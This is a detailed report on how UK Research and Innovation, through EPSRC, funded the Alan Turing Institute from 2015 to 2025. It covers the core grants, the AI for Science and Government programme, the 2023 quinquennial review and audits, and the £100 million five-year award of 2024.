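# UK Research and Innovation's core funding of the Alan Turing Institute

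## The institute, its funder and the core grants before 2024

The Alan Turing Institute ("the Turing") is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. It is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, with offices in the British Library in London. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of research, founded it in March 2015 with University College London and the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, had recommended a national institute for data science. The Turing added artificial intelligence to its remit in 2017, on the government's recommendation.

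EPSRC was a free-standing research council when it helped to found the Turing. In 2018 the government brought the research councils together in UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public body that funds most government-backed research, and EPSRC became one of its nine councils. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which has sponsored UKRI since 2023, gives UKRI its budget. UKRI divides the budget among its councils, and EPSRC awards the Turing a grant out of its share. The Turing uses some of this money to make research grants of its own. In 2022/23 these came to £11.2 million, according to The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2022-23*, and Cambridge and Oxford received about £1.4 million each.

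### What core funding pays for

Core funding keeps the institute running and is not tied to one project. An independent panel examined the Turing for its funder, EPSRC, in 2023. The resulting *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) lists the costs that core funding covers: office rent and facilities, IT, the chair and the executive, the legal, finance and personnel departments, capital spending and depreciation. Core funding also pays some or all of the cost of communications, events and programme management, and supports part of the research.

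Programme funding is money for a named set of research projects, with its own aims and end date. The largest such programme in these years, AI for Science and Government, brought the Turing £9.1 million in 2022/23. The Turing's accounts record core grants as unrestricted income, which the trustees may spend on any of the charity's purposes, and most programme grants as restricted income. But in 2022/23 the Turing recorded a £1.8 million EPSRC award as unrestricted, although it was meant for work on net zero, health and responsible AI.

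The distinction matters because few outside funders want to pay for administration such as payroll. A company or charity will sponsor a project on aircraft control or disease, and more readily if the institute already has lawyers, computers and a building. This is the leverage argument for core funding, that it helps to attract further money from other sources. In 2022/23 the core award and a supplement to it came to about £15 million, under a third of the Turing's total income of £52.5 million.

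### EPSRC as funder and as member

EPSRC is also one of the company's six legal members, known as founder members, alongside the five universities. Under the agreement they signed in 2015, each founder member appointed one trustee, and these trustees always had to form a majority of the board. At the time of the 2022/23 accounts, there were six of these trustees and five independent ones.

A funder and a member have somewhat different interests. A funder wants the most research for its money and must be free to cut a grant or spend the money elsewhere, while a trustee has a legal duty to the charity, which benefits from a larger and longer grant. EPSRC's appointee, Neil Viner, therefore sat on a board whose main financial concern was EPSRC's funding decisions. He also chaired the board's Audit and Risk Committee, which oversaw finance and internal controls, while UKRI's own auditors were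 responsible for checking how the Turing accounted for UKRI's grants. None of this implies misconduct, and a board seat is useful to a funder, which sees the budget early and hears of problems before the annual report comes out. But it meant that EPSRC was not a fully independent judge of how the institute was run.

EPSRC's seat did not give it control, because the 2015 agreement gave every board member a veto. The panel told EPSRC that this had made some decisions slow and difficult. Since any member could block a change to how the Turing was governed, EPSRC's real power was its ability to attach conditions to the next grant. The founder members approved a revised agreement in February 2024 (The Alan Turing Institute, 2024), when new core funding depended on reform.

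### The grants in order

According to the University of Cambridge's announcement at the founding, the government launched the Turing with £42 million over five years, and the founding universities promised £5 million each, £25 million in total.

Later accounts do not fully match these terms. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2021–22* dates EPSRC's initial five-year award to 2016. When the two sides reconciled the payments for this first phase, they counted it as running for five and a half years, from April 2015 to September 2020. The Turing received a further £2.955 million from the reconciliation, which it booked in 2021/22. The report does not give the award's total alongside that figure, so it is unclear whether the extra sum was additional to the £42 million or part of it.

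The awards that followed were shorter. In November 2019 EPSRC granted £10 million for running costs over two years, 2020/21 and 2021/22, and it paid the British Library rent separately, at about £1 million a year. A public grant record, UKRI's *The Alan Turing Institute 21/22*, describes EPSRC's support after the first phase as a "short-term commitment" to keep core activity going. It also suggests that EPSRC had reason to put off a long-term settlement because it was working on a bigger role for the Turing, at the centre of a possible national AI programme run by UKRI, and those plans were not yet clear.

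For 2021/22 EPSRC added another £10 million. This addition is easy to confuse with the two-year award, which was for the same amount and an overlapping period, but it had a different purpose. According to UKRI's record, the money was meant to build the foundations of Turing 2.0, the strategy that the institute did not publish until March 2023. The institute had spent all of it by the end of that month.

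In 2022/23 the core award rose to £10 million for a single year, and EPSRC gave a further £5 million as an "Ecosystem Leadership Award", again to help the institute move towards Turing 2.0. For 2023/24 EPSRC awarded £10 million, which this time included the rent.

| Period | Source and purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First five years from 2015 | Government money | £42m |
| First five years from 2015 | Five founding universities, £5m each | £25m |
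| 2020/21 and 2021/22 | EPSRC, running costs | £10m (£5m a year) |
| 2020/21 and 2021/22 | EPSRC, rent | about £1m a year |
| 2020/21 | EPSRC, "additional funding", purpose unclear | £7.3m |
| 2021/22 | EPSRC, reconciliation of the first phase | £2.955m |
| 2021/22 | EPSRC, additional award for Turing 2.0 | £10m |
| 2022/23 | EPSRC, running costs | £10.1m |
| 2022/23 | EPSRC, Ecosystem Leadership Award | £5m |
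| 2023/24 | EPSRC, running costs and rent | £10m |

The accounts list £7.3 million in additional funding from EPSRC for 2020/21, next to the core grant. The note that explains the following year's £10 million does not explain this sum, which may not be core funding.

A more consequential difficulty concerns the figure of £15 million a year, which the review panel gave as the level of EPSRC's core funding over "the past two years". No single line in the accounts matches it. The figure does come out if one takes 2021/22 and 2022/23, counts the supplements, and leaves aside the rent and the reconciliation: £5 million plus £10 million in one year, £10 million plus £5 million in the next. The panel's wording supports this reading, since it described the sum as core costs together with supplemental funding for research programmes. (If the panel meant to include 2023/24, the August award falls £5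 million short.)

On that reading, the money for running the institute was much less than £15 million. It was about £6 million in 2021/22, including rent, and £10 million in 2022/23. The trustees called the £10 million for Turing 2.0 a one-off. The panel's figure therefore mixes regular and exceptional payments, which matters when it is used as a baseline for later grants.

### One funder, one year at a time

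The universities' original grants to the Turing ended in 2021, and the board then agreed interim terms that reduced all the partner universities' contributions until March 2023. The five founding universities still provided £0.9 million in 2021/22 and £1.4 million in 2022/23, but the Turing booked these sums as restricted income, separate from money for general running costs. By the end of 2023, the review panel took it as settled that the founding universities no longer paid core funding. It observed that their earlier investment had accompanied the first round of public money and carried no promise about later rounds. EPSRC was now the only core funder, though the universities still had their seats on the board.

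With EPSRC as its only remaining core funder, the institute could plan only as far ahead as EPSRC's awards lasted. EPSRC made the 2023/24 award in August, four months after the financial year began, so the Turing had to pay salaries and rent for those months without a core award for the year. The award then covered about eight more months. A manager who wanted to fill a post in the finance department that autumn had core money for the salary until March and no promise of any after that. She could offer a short contract, which a good candidate might well refuse, or a permanent one, which left the institute with the risk that the next award would be late or smaller.

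The Turing's grants to universities for research projects could run for up to 36 months, and under charity accounting rules it recorded the full expected cost in the year it made the grant. For a project costing £300,000 a year for three years, the Turing would have to set £900,000 against a single year's income, before any core income was certain for the other two years.

An institute in this position can save money and delay expansion. The trustees aimed to hold at least six months' operating costs in reserve, roughly £10 million in both 2022 and 2023. Free reserves were higher, at £25.1 million in March 2022 and £14.1 million a year later, though the one-off payments of 2021/22 probably account for part of the excess, so it does not reflect caution alone. In March 2023 the Turing also had £9.9 million, about as much as a year's core award, set aside for projects that would advance Turing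 2.0, partly so that it could expand them quickly "once longer-term funding is confirmed".

The harm done by the single-year funding model is hard to measure. The review panel called the model detrimental and concluded that the Turing could not plan for the longer term or build multi-year programmes without taking on significant risk. The panel was independent, but its witnesses included the institute's leaders, who had reason to want longer grants. The Turing's workforce still grew, from 238 in the year to March 2021 to 437 in the year to March 2024, according to Open Charities' *The Alan Turing Institute*. The institute also signed a five-year partnership with the drug company Roche, so at least one large partner was willing to commit beyond the next EPSRC award.

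The panel's point still holds despite this growth, because the institute was taking the risk that the panel described. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* shows that income from government grants fell by about £10 million in 2023/24. Spending still rose, and the Turing spent £7.9 million more than it received. It had reserves to draw on, but another year or two like that would have used up most of them.

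Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a national institute for research with health data, had better terms than the Turing. After a similar five-yearly review in 2022, its nine core funders awarded it £71.3 million for 2023 to 2028, according to HDR UK (2025). That is a little over £14 million a year, close to the £15 million that the panel attributed to the Turing, but it was fixed for five years and did not depend on a single funder. The Turing did not get funding for a comparable period until 2024, when it was awarded £100 million over five years. UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* mentions this grant alongside the panel's call for sustained core funding.

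## Programme funding and the case of AI for Science and Government

UKRI provided the Turing's core funding a year or two at a time, but it also paid the institute to run a five-year research programme, AI for Science and Government (ASG). In 2021/22 the institute received £12.1 million for ASG and £9.0 million in core funding, excluding the extra £10 million for Turing 2.0.

UKRI announced the award on 19 December 2018, according to the University of Southampton's *£48 million funding boost to spearhead new research* (2018). The money came from the Strategic Priorities Fund, which UKRI used to encourage research across disciplines. The University of Oxford's *New data science and AI research project after £48 million government funding* lists EPSRC and the research councils for biology, medicine, the environment and large scientific facilities as participants. It also lists the Home Office,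 the Ministry of Justice and the Department of Health and Social Care as providing policy support. But UKRI's *AI and Data Science for Engineering, Health and Government (ASG)*, a later page on the same programme, lists only EPSRC and the Medical Research Council as funders, with EPSRC in the lead. The other three councils probably collaborated without funding the main award.

### The size of the award

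Oxford's notice puts the programme's funding at £39.3 million, while UKRI's page and an Alan Turing Institute job advertisement, *Research Project Manager, AI for Science and Government (ASG)*, both give £38.8 million. The lower figure is better supported, because the funder and the recipient both used it after the award. It also fits the £48 million in the headline of UKRI's announcement, which is the exact sum of £38.8 million and the £9.2 million that UKRI gave to a second programme on the same day.

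The accounts cannot confirm either figure. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2020–21* (2021) and the next three reports record £33.8 million of ASG income between April 2019 and March 2024. That leaves £5 million for the programme's first months, a large sum for a programme that had barely started. UKRI may have paid some of the money in advance, or the Turing may have received less than the full budget.

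The end date is also slightly unclear. UKRI dates the programme from 2018 to 2023. The Turing's chair wrote in the 2022/23 report that ASG had ended during that year, but a note to the accounts in the same volume gave the end date as 31 December 2023. Both can be roughly right, because ASG income in 2023/24 was only £0.2 million, so little work can have remained after March 2023.

### From themes to university grants

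The award named four areas that the research should transform: engineering and urban planning, health, the physical and life sciences, and criminal justice. Research in the first area was to use "digital twins", computer models of a physical object or system that draw on data from the real one. The Turing later organised the work into five themes, adding one for shared tools and practices. During the pandemic it started three two-year projects that cut across the themes, including one on how local and national government could withstand future shocks.

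ASG spanned the institute's existing research programmes, and the Turing spent the money both on its own staff and on grants to universities and other institutes. For example, a project with four research institutes in Norwich cost £600,000, half from ASG and half from a separate award by the biology council. It paid for up to six researchers in year-long posts to apply machine learning to questions such as how genetic changes in plants affect crop yields.

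The accounts list grants by recipient, not by programme, so they don't show how much ASG money went to each university. In 2021/22, ASG's largest year, the Turing awarded £15.8 million in grants from all its funds, including £1.7 million to Oxford, £1.2 million to Cambridge and £1.0 million to Newcastle. The grants continued after ASG ended. They fell to £11.2 million in 2022/23 but had risen to £14.6 million by 2024/25, so the Turing must have had other money to award.

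The programme's management board consisted of the theme leaders, representatives of EPSRC and the delivery partners, and independent members from the Turing's partner universities. The theme leaders therefore helped to oversee their own work. Members of an external advisory board, chaired by the computer scientist Wendy Hall, were chosen partly for their independence from ASG, but the board could only advise. EPSRC both funded the programme and reviewed it at mid-term, as well as sitting on the management board. Adrian Smith, then the Turing's director, called the review positive, though his statement gave none of its findings. Alan Wilson, who had helped to win the grant and led the programme, stood down in March 2021, and two new leaders took over the following month.

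### What ASG produced

The Turing counted more than 400 researchers and 200 partner organisations involved in ASG, and over 600 papers and policy reports published by its researchers. These totals are weak evidence of whether anyone used the results. Individual projects are better evidence, although most drew on several of the institute's programmes and ASG's share of the cost is unknown.

The Health Index, an official statistic that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) launched in 2022, is one of the clearest cases of a public body using the Turing's work. The index combines more than 50 measures, from cancer rates to air pollution, into a yearly score for England and for each local authority. A Turing team led by Anna Freni Sterrantino tested whether the ONS had chosen suitable measures and combined them soundly. On the team's advice, the ONS changed the weights so that no single measure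 would count for too much or too little.

The "data safe haven" is software for setting up secure computing environments in which researchers can analyse sensitive records, such as health data. A project team chooses one of five security levels, and the software builds an environment to match. The Alan Turing Institute started this work in 2018 and made the code freely available in 2022/23. According to the institute, the University of Nottingham had by then installed the software and was using it for several health and engineering projects. This is good evidence that it was useful to at least one organisation outside the institute.

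IceNet, a system for forecasting Arctic sea ice, performed impressively in tests, but there is less evidence that it was used. The Turing and the British Antarctic Survey trained it on more than 30 years of observations and over 2,000 years of simulated climate data. It forecast ice cover up to six months ahead and outperformed the leading physics-based model at two months or more. In 2021 the researchers planned to turn it into a public tool for conservationists. Four years later the Turing was still developing it, by then for Arctic shipping as well.

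### UKRI money for safe and ethical AI

The Turing's best-known work on this subject is its 2019 guidance on AI ethics and safety for the public sector, produced with two government bodies, the Office for AI and the Government Digital Service. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023-24* describes guidance on AI ethics and explainability as the first of its kind in the world and the most cited, but does not link it to any grant. There is no good reason to credit ASG with the guidance. ASG could have paid for it, given the timing and the criminal justice theme's intended coverage of ethical foundations as well as technical tools, but core funding could equally have done so.

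The Turing's accounts include a fund for safe and ethical AI, which had £0.6 million left in March 2025. None of the money came from UKRI. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* traces the fund to two £1 million donations in 2019, one from Google's AI company DeepMind and one from the Aphorism Foundation. The Turing spent only £121,000 of it in 2024/25.

Two UKRI awards are explicitly connected to responsible AI. The first is the £1.8 million award of 2022/23 for net zero, health and responsible AI, which the accounts do not divide between the three subjects. The second is £750,000 that the Turing shared with the Digital Good Network and the Ada Lovelace Institute to bring the public's views into AI research, according to a press release on Publicnow (2024). An equal split would have given the Turing £250,000. The two awards total about £2.5 million, and the Turing's work on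 responsible AI certainly received less than that.

This counts only spending that can be traced, and actual spending may have been higher. ASG helped to support the first international guidelines for reporting clinical trials of AI, which appeared in three medical journals in 2020, and many people would count that as safety work. Because the accounts sort money by funder, they have no line for a subject that ran through several programmes, and neither UKRI nor anyone else can use them to work out what the institute spent on making AI safe.

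### Other awards, and a scheme with a similar name

The second programme in the 2018 announcement was Living with Machines, a five-year history project run with the British Library and funded by the Arts and Humanities Research Council. Its researchers used AI to study how mechanisation changed ordinary lives in the nineteenth century. They wrote software that finds features on old maps and ran it on more than 16,000 Ordnance Survey sheets to trace the spread of buildings and railways. The Turing recorded £7.3 million for the project over the five years to March 2024, and nothing the year after.

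EPSRC also pays the Turing to run the Digital Twinning Network Plus, which connects digital twin researchers across the UK. The network brought in £0.2 million in 2024/25, and the Turing was holding another £1 million that EPSRC had paid in advance.

The Turing claimed £837,579 too much in spending against the Ecosystem Leadership Award, the £5 million supplement of 2022/23. It repaid that sum, about a sixth of the award, to EPSRC in September 2025. It also had to restate its accounts for 2023/24, which raised that year's deficit from £7.9 million to £8.8 million. The trustees had booked the award as unrestricted income, but even flexible money from a research council has terms, which UKRI can check through funding assurance, its audit of grants.

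Most of the money for the Turing AI Fellowships, by contrast, does not go to the institute. The fellowships began as a £46 million government scheme to keep and attract leading AI researchers. According to UKRI, EPSRC runs the scheme in partnership with the Office for AI and the Turing. The Turing manages the first phase through a grant from EPSRC. Its accounts show about £6.4 million for sponsored fellowships over the five years to March 2025, by which time it had spent the whole fund.

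Later rounds are less closely tied to the institute. In November 2026 UKRI announced 20 new fellows, with more than £39 million of government funding, a sum easily confused with the ASG award because the two are similar in size. EPSRC runs both schemes, and the fellows named in the announcement work at universities such as Glasgow, Exeter and King's College London. For one of the schemes, UKRI's *Turing AI Global Fellowships* requires each fellow to be an academic employee of an eligible UK organisation. The £39 million does not count towards UKRI's funding of the Turing.

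### When programmes end

The Charity Commission's *Financial history* gives the Turing's yearly income from government grants. The table shows those totals beside the main items in the institute's accounts. "EPSRC supplements" are one-off awards on top of the core grant, and "other" is the remainder.

| Year | Government grants | ASG | EPSRC core | EPSRC supplements | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
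| 2020/21 | £18.95m | £3.0m | £6.0m | £7.3m | £2.7m |
| 2021/22 | £34.97m | £12.1m | £9.0m | £10.2m | £3.8m |
| 2022/23 | £32.13m | £9.1m | £10.1m | £6.8m | £6.1m |
| 2023/24 | £21.87m | £0.2m | £10.0m | £5.6m | £6.0m |
| 2024/25 | £24.16m | none | £17.8m | £0.2m | £6.2m |

The original accounts label the £7.3 million supplement in 2020/21 as COVID-19 funding, although the following year's accounts call it only "additional funding". It was emergency money, so it does not indicate EPSRC's normal level of support.

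Between 2021/22 and 2023/24, income from government grants fell by £13.1 million. The largest cause by far was the end of ASG, income from which fell by £11.8 million. The EPSRC supplements shrank by £4.6 million, mainly because the £10 million for Turing 2.0 was not repeated, and Living with Machines was winding down. A new £5 million EPSRC award for AI and digital twins and a slight rise in the core grant partly offset these falls.

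The peak was partly due to timing. ASG income was unusually low in 2020/21, and £2.7 million of that year's £3.0 million was an estimate for the four months from December 2020, when the programme's second phase began. Averaged over 2020/21 and 2021/22, ASG brought in about £7.5 million a year, so research activity probably rose and fell less sharply than the income recorded in the register.

The recovery in 2024/25 came entirely from the core grant. Other government grants fell from £26.0 million in 2021/22 to £11.9 million in 2023/24 and £6.4 million in 2024/25. Over the same period, the Turing's income from government contracts rose from £2.7 million to £12.9 million, much of it probably for defence and security work. Government grants and contracts together came to £37.1 million in 2024/25, close to the highest total of the five years, but a far smaller part of the money than before was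 for research programmes like ASG.

Costs did not fall when programme income did. Spending from restricted funds fell from £33.1 million in 2022/23 to £15.6 million in 2023/24, while spending from general funds rose from £14.2 million to £37.4 million. Defence work accounts for some of this rise, because the Turing's trading company books its costs under general funds, but trading income grew by only £5.1 million. The institute was evidently paying for a good deal of research with money it could have kept or used elsewhere.

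Some of this spending continued work that ASG had supported. ASG had paid for the first two projects in the Turing's alliance with the Met Office, the national weather service, and digital twins had been one of ASG's main themes. In 2024 the trustees moved £1.6 million from general funds into work with the Met Office on forecasting extreme weather, and £3 million into a new centre for digital twins. By March 2025, £2.1 million of that £4.6 million was left, and the Turing was already closing projects that did not fit its new strategy.

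## The 2023 review and the £100 million grant of 2024

The quinquennial review gave EPSRC grounds for replacing its single-year awards with a longer grant. UKRI reviews every institute it funds, and EPSRC ran this review on its behalf. Under the terms of reference, which EPSRC published with the findings, the panel had to judge the Turing's past work, plans and value for money, and make recommendations on "longer term, sustained and secure funding". That wording favoured a new grant, although the panel could have recommended a smaller one or another form of support. The former prime minister Tony Blair and the former foreign secretary William Hague wanted to wind down the institute's functions altogether, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024).

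### The panel and its witnesses

Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the panel. Its six outside members came from the London School of Economics, Oxford Brookes University, the Department for Transport, the industry group UKQuantum and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which supplied two. None came from a founding university, but the two from Dstl worked for an organisation with a stake in the Turing. Dstl was one of the institute's partners, and The Alan Turing Institute records that Dstl paid for a defence research centre that opened there in January 2023.

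Kedar Pandya, an EPSRC director, sat with the panel as its adviser. He was also the official responsible for the funding decision, so he helped with advice that the panel addressed to him. An adviser who knows the budget can stop a panel from recommending things the funder cannot do, but can also steer it away from criticising the funder. There is little sign that Pandya steered the panel in this way, since it criticised EPSRC's single-year awards and directed several of its recommendations at EPSRC.

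The panel first met in May 2023 and interviewed about 60 people before it finished in December. More than half of them had a job or an advisory role at the Turing. Only seven were academics from British universities with no stated role at the institute, and two of those worked at University College London, a founder member. The panel also heard from companies, government departments and researchers abroad. In September, before it had finished the interviews, it gave its draft findings to the Turing's chief executive and chair.

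### Good research and a poor fit with the universities

The panel saw "strong evidence" of high-quality research. It was especially impressed by the Turing's research software engineers, a group it thought no university could match. Companies and overseas partners liked being able to reach academics at several universities through one organisation. The panel also praised a laboratory that the Turing had set up with the Royal Statistical Society during the pandemic. The laboratory brought statisticians together to answer the government's questions about COVID-19, work that an ordinary research grant could not easily have paid for.

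The panel's description of Project Bluebird, one of its examples, makes the project sound more advanced than it was. The panel said that the project, a partnership with the air traffic company NATS, was delivering an AI system that could control a section of airspace in live trials. But the trials of summer 2023 used a simulation and historical data. Two years later, The Alan Turing Institute still described live "shadow" trials, alongside human controllers, as an ambition.

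Several academics complained that the Turing competed with universities for grants and contracts. Some people told the panel that a single university could have carried out some of the institute's programmes, while others said the opposite. The list of interviewees included few outside academics, so it is unclear how common the complaint was. The rivalry is understandable, because EPSRC expected core funding to help the Turing win money elsewhere, and universities wanted some of the same money. The panel asked the Turing to keep using its core funding to attract other money but to compete less with universities, and these aims are in tension. To address this, it recommended that EPSRC and the Turing agree which UKRI competitions the institute could enter.

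The panel was blunter about governance. It found the board members' vetoes hard to justify now that the founding universities no longer paid core funding, and said the structure had to "change fundamentally". It thought the board gave too much weight to the founding universities, and researchers elsewhere felt shut out.

The panel also struggled to work out from the Turing's documents how the institute had spent its core funding, and it received no financial projections for the next five years. The panel's account of what core funding was for is not entirely clear either. The panel lists mostly running costs, but elsewhere expects the money to go "primarily" on leading research and on bringing researchers together. Both can be true only if the grant is much larger than the running costs.

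The panel only partly defined a "national institute". It named four features: working with the whole field, being independent, representing the UK abroad and having a clear role in relation to government. It left the rest to a wider discussion, and gave EPSRC, DSIT and the Turing until March 2024 to define the institute's role.

### The two audits

UKRI's auditors examined governance and the use of grants alongside the review, and EPSRC published summaries of both audits. They gave "moderate" assurance on governance, meaning some improvements were necessary. They found a good system overall, with proper discussion of risk, but saw a case for the Turing to appoint an internal auditor. They also thought clearer reporting requirements from EPSRC would ease tensions between the two organisations.

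The auditors reached a milder verdict than the panel because they mainly checked whether committees and controls worked, while the panel looked at whose interests the board served. A board can manage risk well and still represent too few universities. The auditors did agree with the panel that the founder members needed to update the constitution.

The funding audit went worse. UKRI gave "limited" assurance and identified three faults.

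The first was in timesheets. UKRI's terms required staff to record their hours on its projects, but the Turing did not do this consistently. If a researcher earning £50,000 divided her time equally between two UKRI projects, the institute would charge £25,000 to each, but without timesheets it could not show that the split was equal. The auditors therefore could not rely on the staff costs for anyone who worked less than full time on a single UKRI project.

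The second fault was that the Turing had no method for calculating how much a research grant should pay towards overheads such as office space and the finance department. It charged a flat rate that it had agreed with EPSRC as an interim solution. Since core funding already paid for rent and administration, too high a rate could have made UKRI pay some of these costs twice.

The third was that the Turing reported core spending on a cash basis, counting a cost when it paid the bill. Under accruals accounting, it would have counted the cost when it received the goods or services. The difference matters most when grants are short. If a contractor finishes work in March and the Turing pays in April, cash accounting moves the cost into the next financial year and possibly onto the next award.

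EPSRC was partly responsible for two of these faults, because it had agreed the flat rate and its earlier guidance had led to the cash accounting. The audit summary reports no missing money, and the Turing's outside auditors had approved its 2022/23 accounts without qualification. UKRI nevertheless decided that, until the Turing could show it had fixed the problems, it would examine the institute's final spending statement for each grant more closely before making the last payment. Such checks should catch errors like the £837,579 that the Turing later repaid, though the accounts do not record how that error was found.

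### Four conditions for more money

The panel supported five more years of core funding on four conditions.

| Condition | What the Turing had to provide | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | A revised constitution, agreed with EPSRC, and a written plan setting out the changes | December 2024, preferably before any new core award |
| Strategy | Details of what Turing 2.0 would do and what results to expect | March 2024 |
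| Implementation | Objectives, milestones, performance measures and a list of activities to start, stop or change | March 2024 |
| Finance | A five-year plan for income and spending, with monitoring by EPSRC | March 2024 |

The wording left EPSRC some freedom over when to release the money. According to the panel's summary, the Turing must meet the conditions before it receives core funding. The fuller text allows EPSRC to release money once the two sides have resolved the conditions "or have a clear timeline" for doing so, which means EPSRC could pay before the conditions were met. However, the heading above the detailed list requires both a resolution and a timeline.

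The panel's main recommendation was that EPSRC provide at least £15 million a year for at least five years. It also told EPSRC to state clearly how the Turing could use the money, and warned UKRI against copying the 2015 arrangements in any other institute without understanding their consequences.

### From the review to the award

In December 2023 EPSRC's council asked Pandya for updates on the review at later meetings (EPSRC, 2023). EPSRC (2024) records a March briefing on the review's background and recommendations. The Turing's founder members had already dealt with the panel's main complaint by adopting a new constitution on 8 February 2024, ten months before the final deadline.

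Under the new rules, each founder member can still have one trustee, but it can only propose a shortlist, and the board makes the appointment. There must be at least as many independent trustees as members' nominees. If the board is evenly split, its independent chair has the casting vote. A casting vote would be of little use if any trustee could block a decision, so the general veto must have been removed.

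The board's membership changed more slowly. When the rules took effect there were five university nominees and four independent trustees, and the nominees kept their majority until one of them retired in April 2025. The Alan Turing Institute dates parity to that June, when Sally Radwan joined as an independent trustee. EPSRC's trustee, Neil Viner, retired in August 2023, and the annual reports name no successor. Pandya now advises the board without being a trustee. A funder's employee therefore no longer has a trustee's legal duty to act for the charity, but Pandya has still advised the panel, been the official responsible for the grant and advised the institute that received it.

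The chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, announced the £100 million in the Budget on 6 March 2024, about seven weeks before Times Higher Education reported on the published review. EPSRC made the award in May, according to the Turing's latest accounts, or in April, according to the previous annual report. The grant runs from April 2024 to March 2029, includes the British Library rent, and provides for a review partway through.

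The new constitution is the only condition that public documents show the Turing had met before the award, though they do not show whether it had given EPSRC the written plan the same condition required. The evidence is much weaker for the conditions on strategy, implementation and finance. In responses dated March 2024, the Turing's chief executive, Jean Innes, wrote that the institute was "actively" addressing the conditions, and Pandya wrote that EPSRC had a plan of action, with some changes made and others under way. Neither wrote that EPSRC had accepted the three plans due that month. When the review came out in April, UKRI quoted Pandya as still working with the Turing to implement the review's recommendations.

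Later events suggest that EPSRC's implementation plan, if it had one, left the hardest choices open. The panel wanted the plan to name the activities that would stop, but the Turing made most of those decisions during 2024/25, when it reviewed more than 100 projects and chose to close, spin out or complete 78 of them. According to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), a parliamentarian asked in September 2025 about the institute's delivery plans and performance measures under the grant. The minister Patrick Vallance replied that the institute had made progress but still needed to move from a broad portfolio to a more focused model. This does not prove that EPSRC broke the panel's terms, because a timeline may have been enough to meet them, but it does mean that the public cannot check whether the conditions restrained EPSRC at all.

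### How much of the money was new

The grant rises by £1 million a year. The last column of the table shows the grant's estimated value in 2023/24 prices, assuming costs rise by 3% a year.

| Year | Grant | Value in 2023/24 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | £18m | £17.5m |
| 2025/26 | £19m | £17.9m |
| 2026/27 | £20m | £18.3m |
| 2027/28 | £21m | £18.7m |
| 2028/29 | £22m | £19.0m |
| Total | £100m | about £91m |

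The panel's minimum of £15 million a year would have come to £75 million over five years, so EPSRC gave £25 million, or a third, more than that. The press made the increase sound much larger. Before the Budget, City A.M.'s *Spring Budget 2024* (2024) reported "an extra £100m" and a doubling of funding. On Budget day, Silicon Republic (2024) reported an additional £100 million that doubled the commitment to the country's whole AI sector. If the £100 million had been extra, the Turing would have received about £175 million over the five years. According to SCL's *Spring Budget 2024* (2024), the Budget promised only to invest "up to £100 million", and UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced* did not compare the grant with earlier funding.

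The UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* (2024) was an official source for the idea of a doubling. It described a "new £50 million package" that brought the total to £100 million. This implies that the Turing would otherwise have received £50 million over five years, or £10 million a year. That matches EPSRC's awards for running costs in 2022/23 and 2023/24, but excludes the £5 million supplement EPSRC added each year.

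An increase of a third better describes what the Turing gained, because the new grant largely replaced the supplements. EPSRC gave no £5 million supplement in 2024/25. The government had some reason to leave the supplements out of its baseline, since the institute could not count on them.

Inflation reduces the gain further. If inflation is 3% a year, maintaining the value of £15 million a year would take £82 million over the five years, so the £100 million grant is a real increase of 22%. The 3% rate matches the general pay rises that the Turing gave in April 2024 and April 2025, and staff account for more than half of its spending. The real increase would be about 26% with inflation at 2%, and about 18% with inflation at 4%.

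The Turing's own costs may be rising faster. Its staff costs per employee rose by about 9% in 2024/25, perhaps partly because it had more scientists and fewer support staff. If costs rose by 9% every year, which is unlikely, the grant would buy barely more than £15 million a year did before.

### Core funding in the first year

In 2024/25 the Turing's core grant income was £17.8 million, after it returned about £0.2 million of the £18 million to EPSRC. Its total income was £49.0 million.

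| Source, 2024/25 | Amount | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| EPSRC core grant | £17.8m | 36% |
| All EPSRC funding, including the core grant | £20.3m | 41% |
| All income | £49.0m | 100% |

(The separate EPSRC entries in the accounts add up to £20.2 million, which gives the same share.)

A year earlier, the £10 million core award had provided 23% of the Turing's income, or 34% with the £5 million supplement, and EPSRC's funding as a whole had provided about 40%. The Turing had therefore become only slightly more dependent on EPSRC, but it could now plan around much more of EPSRC's money.

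The new grant gave the institute some room to do so. The general fund, which receives the core grant, received £20.9 million and spent £16.1 million, and the trustees moved £5 million into new programmes under Turing 2.0. The institute as a whole still ran a deficit of £9.2 million, mainly because it was spending money set aside in earlier years while it started new projects and reviewed old ones.

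The grant has not yet increased the Turing's leverage. For each pound of core funding in 2024/25, the institute received £1.75 from other sources, compared with about £1.95 in 2023/24 and £2.50 in 2022/23, counting the £5 million supplements as core. This ratio is crude, because some partners would probably have paid for their projects anyway, and AI for Science and Government had raised the earlier figures. One year is also too short for a larger core grant to attract new partners, especially while the institute was closing projects. The five-year settlement made core funding more secure, but income from other sources fell by about £6 million between 2022/23 and 2024/25.

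## Government pressure and the midterm review of 2026

The Turing decided to end most of its projects before the government publicly asked it to change direction. In April 2025 its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said that the institute would take forward 22 of its 104 projects, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. The institute later counted 78 projects that it had closed, spun out or completed, which would leave 26. It did not break that figure down, so it is unclear how many projects it cut short.

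Jean Innes, the chief executive, attributed these decisions to the board's new strategy and to the conditions EPSRC had set after the 2023 review. That explains why the Turing had to make cuts but not why they were so deep, since the 2023 panel had asked for a list of activities to stop without naming projects or setting a number. The institute's deficits, about £9 million two years in a row, probably mattered too. The trustees expected the project review and a restructuring of its operational teams to return it to surplus.

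At the end of 2024, 93 staff, about a fifth of the workforce, signed a letter expressing no confidence in the leadership team. The Turing made termination payments to 13 people in 2024/25, up from nine the year before, and set aside £166,000 for further redundancies.

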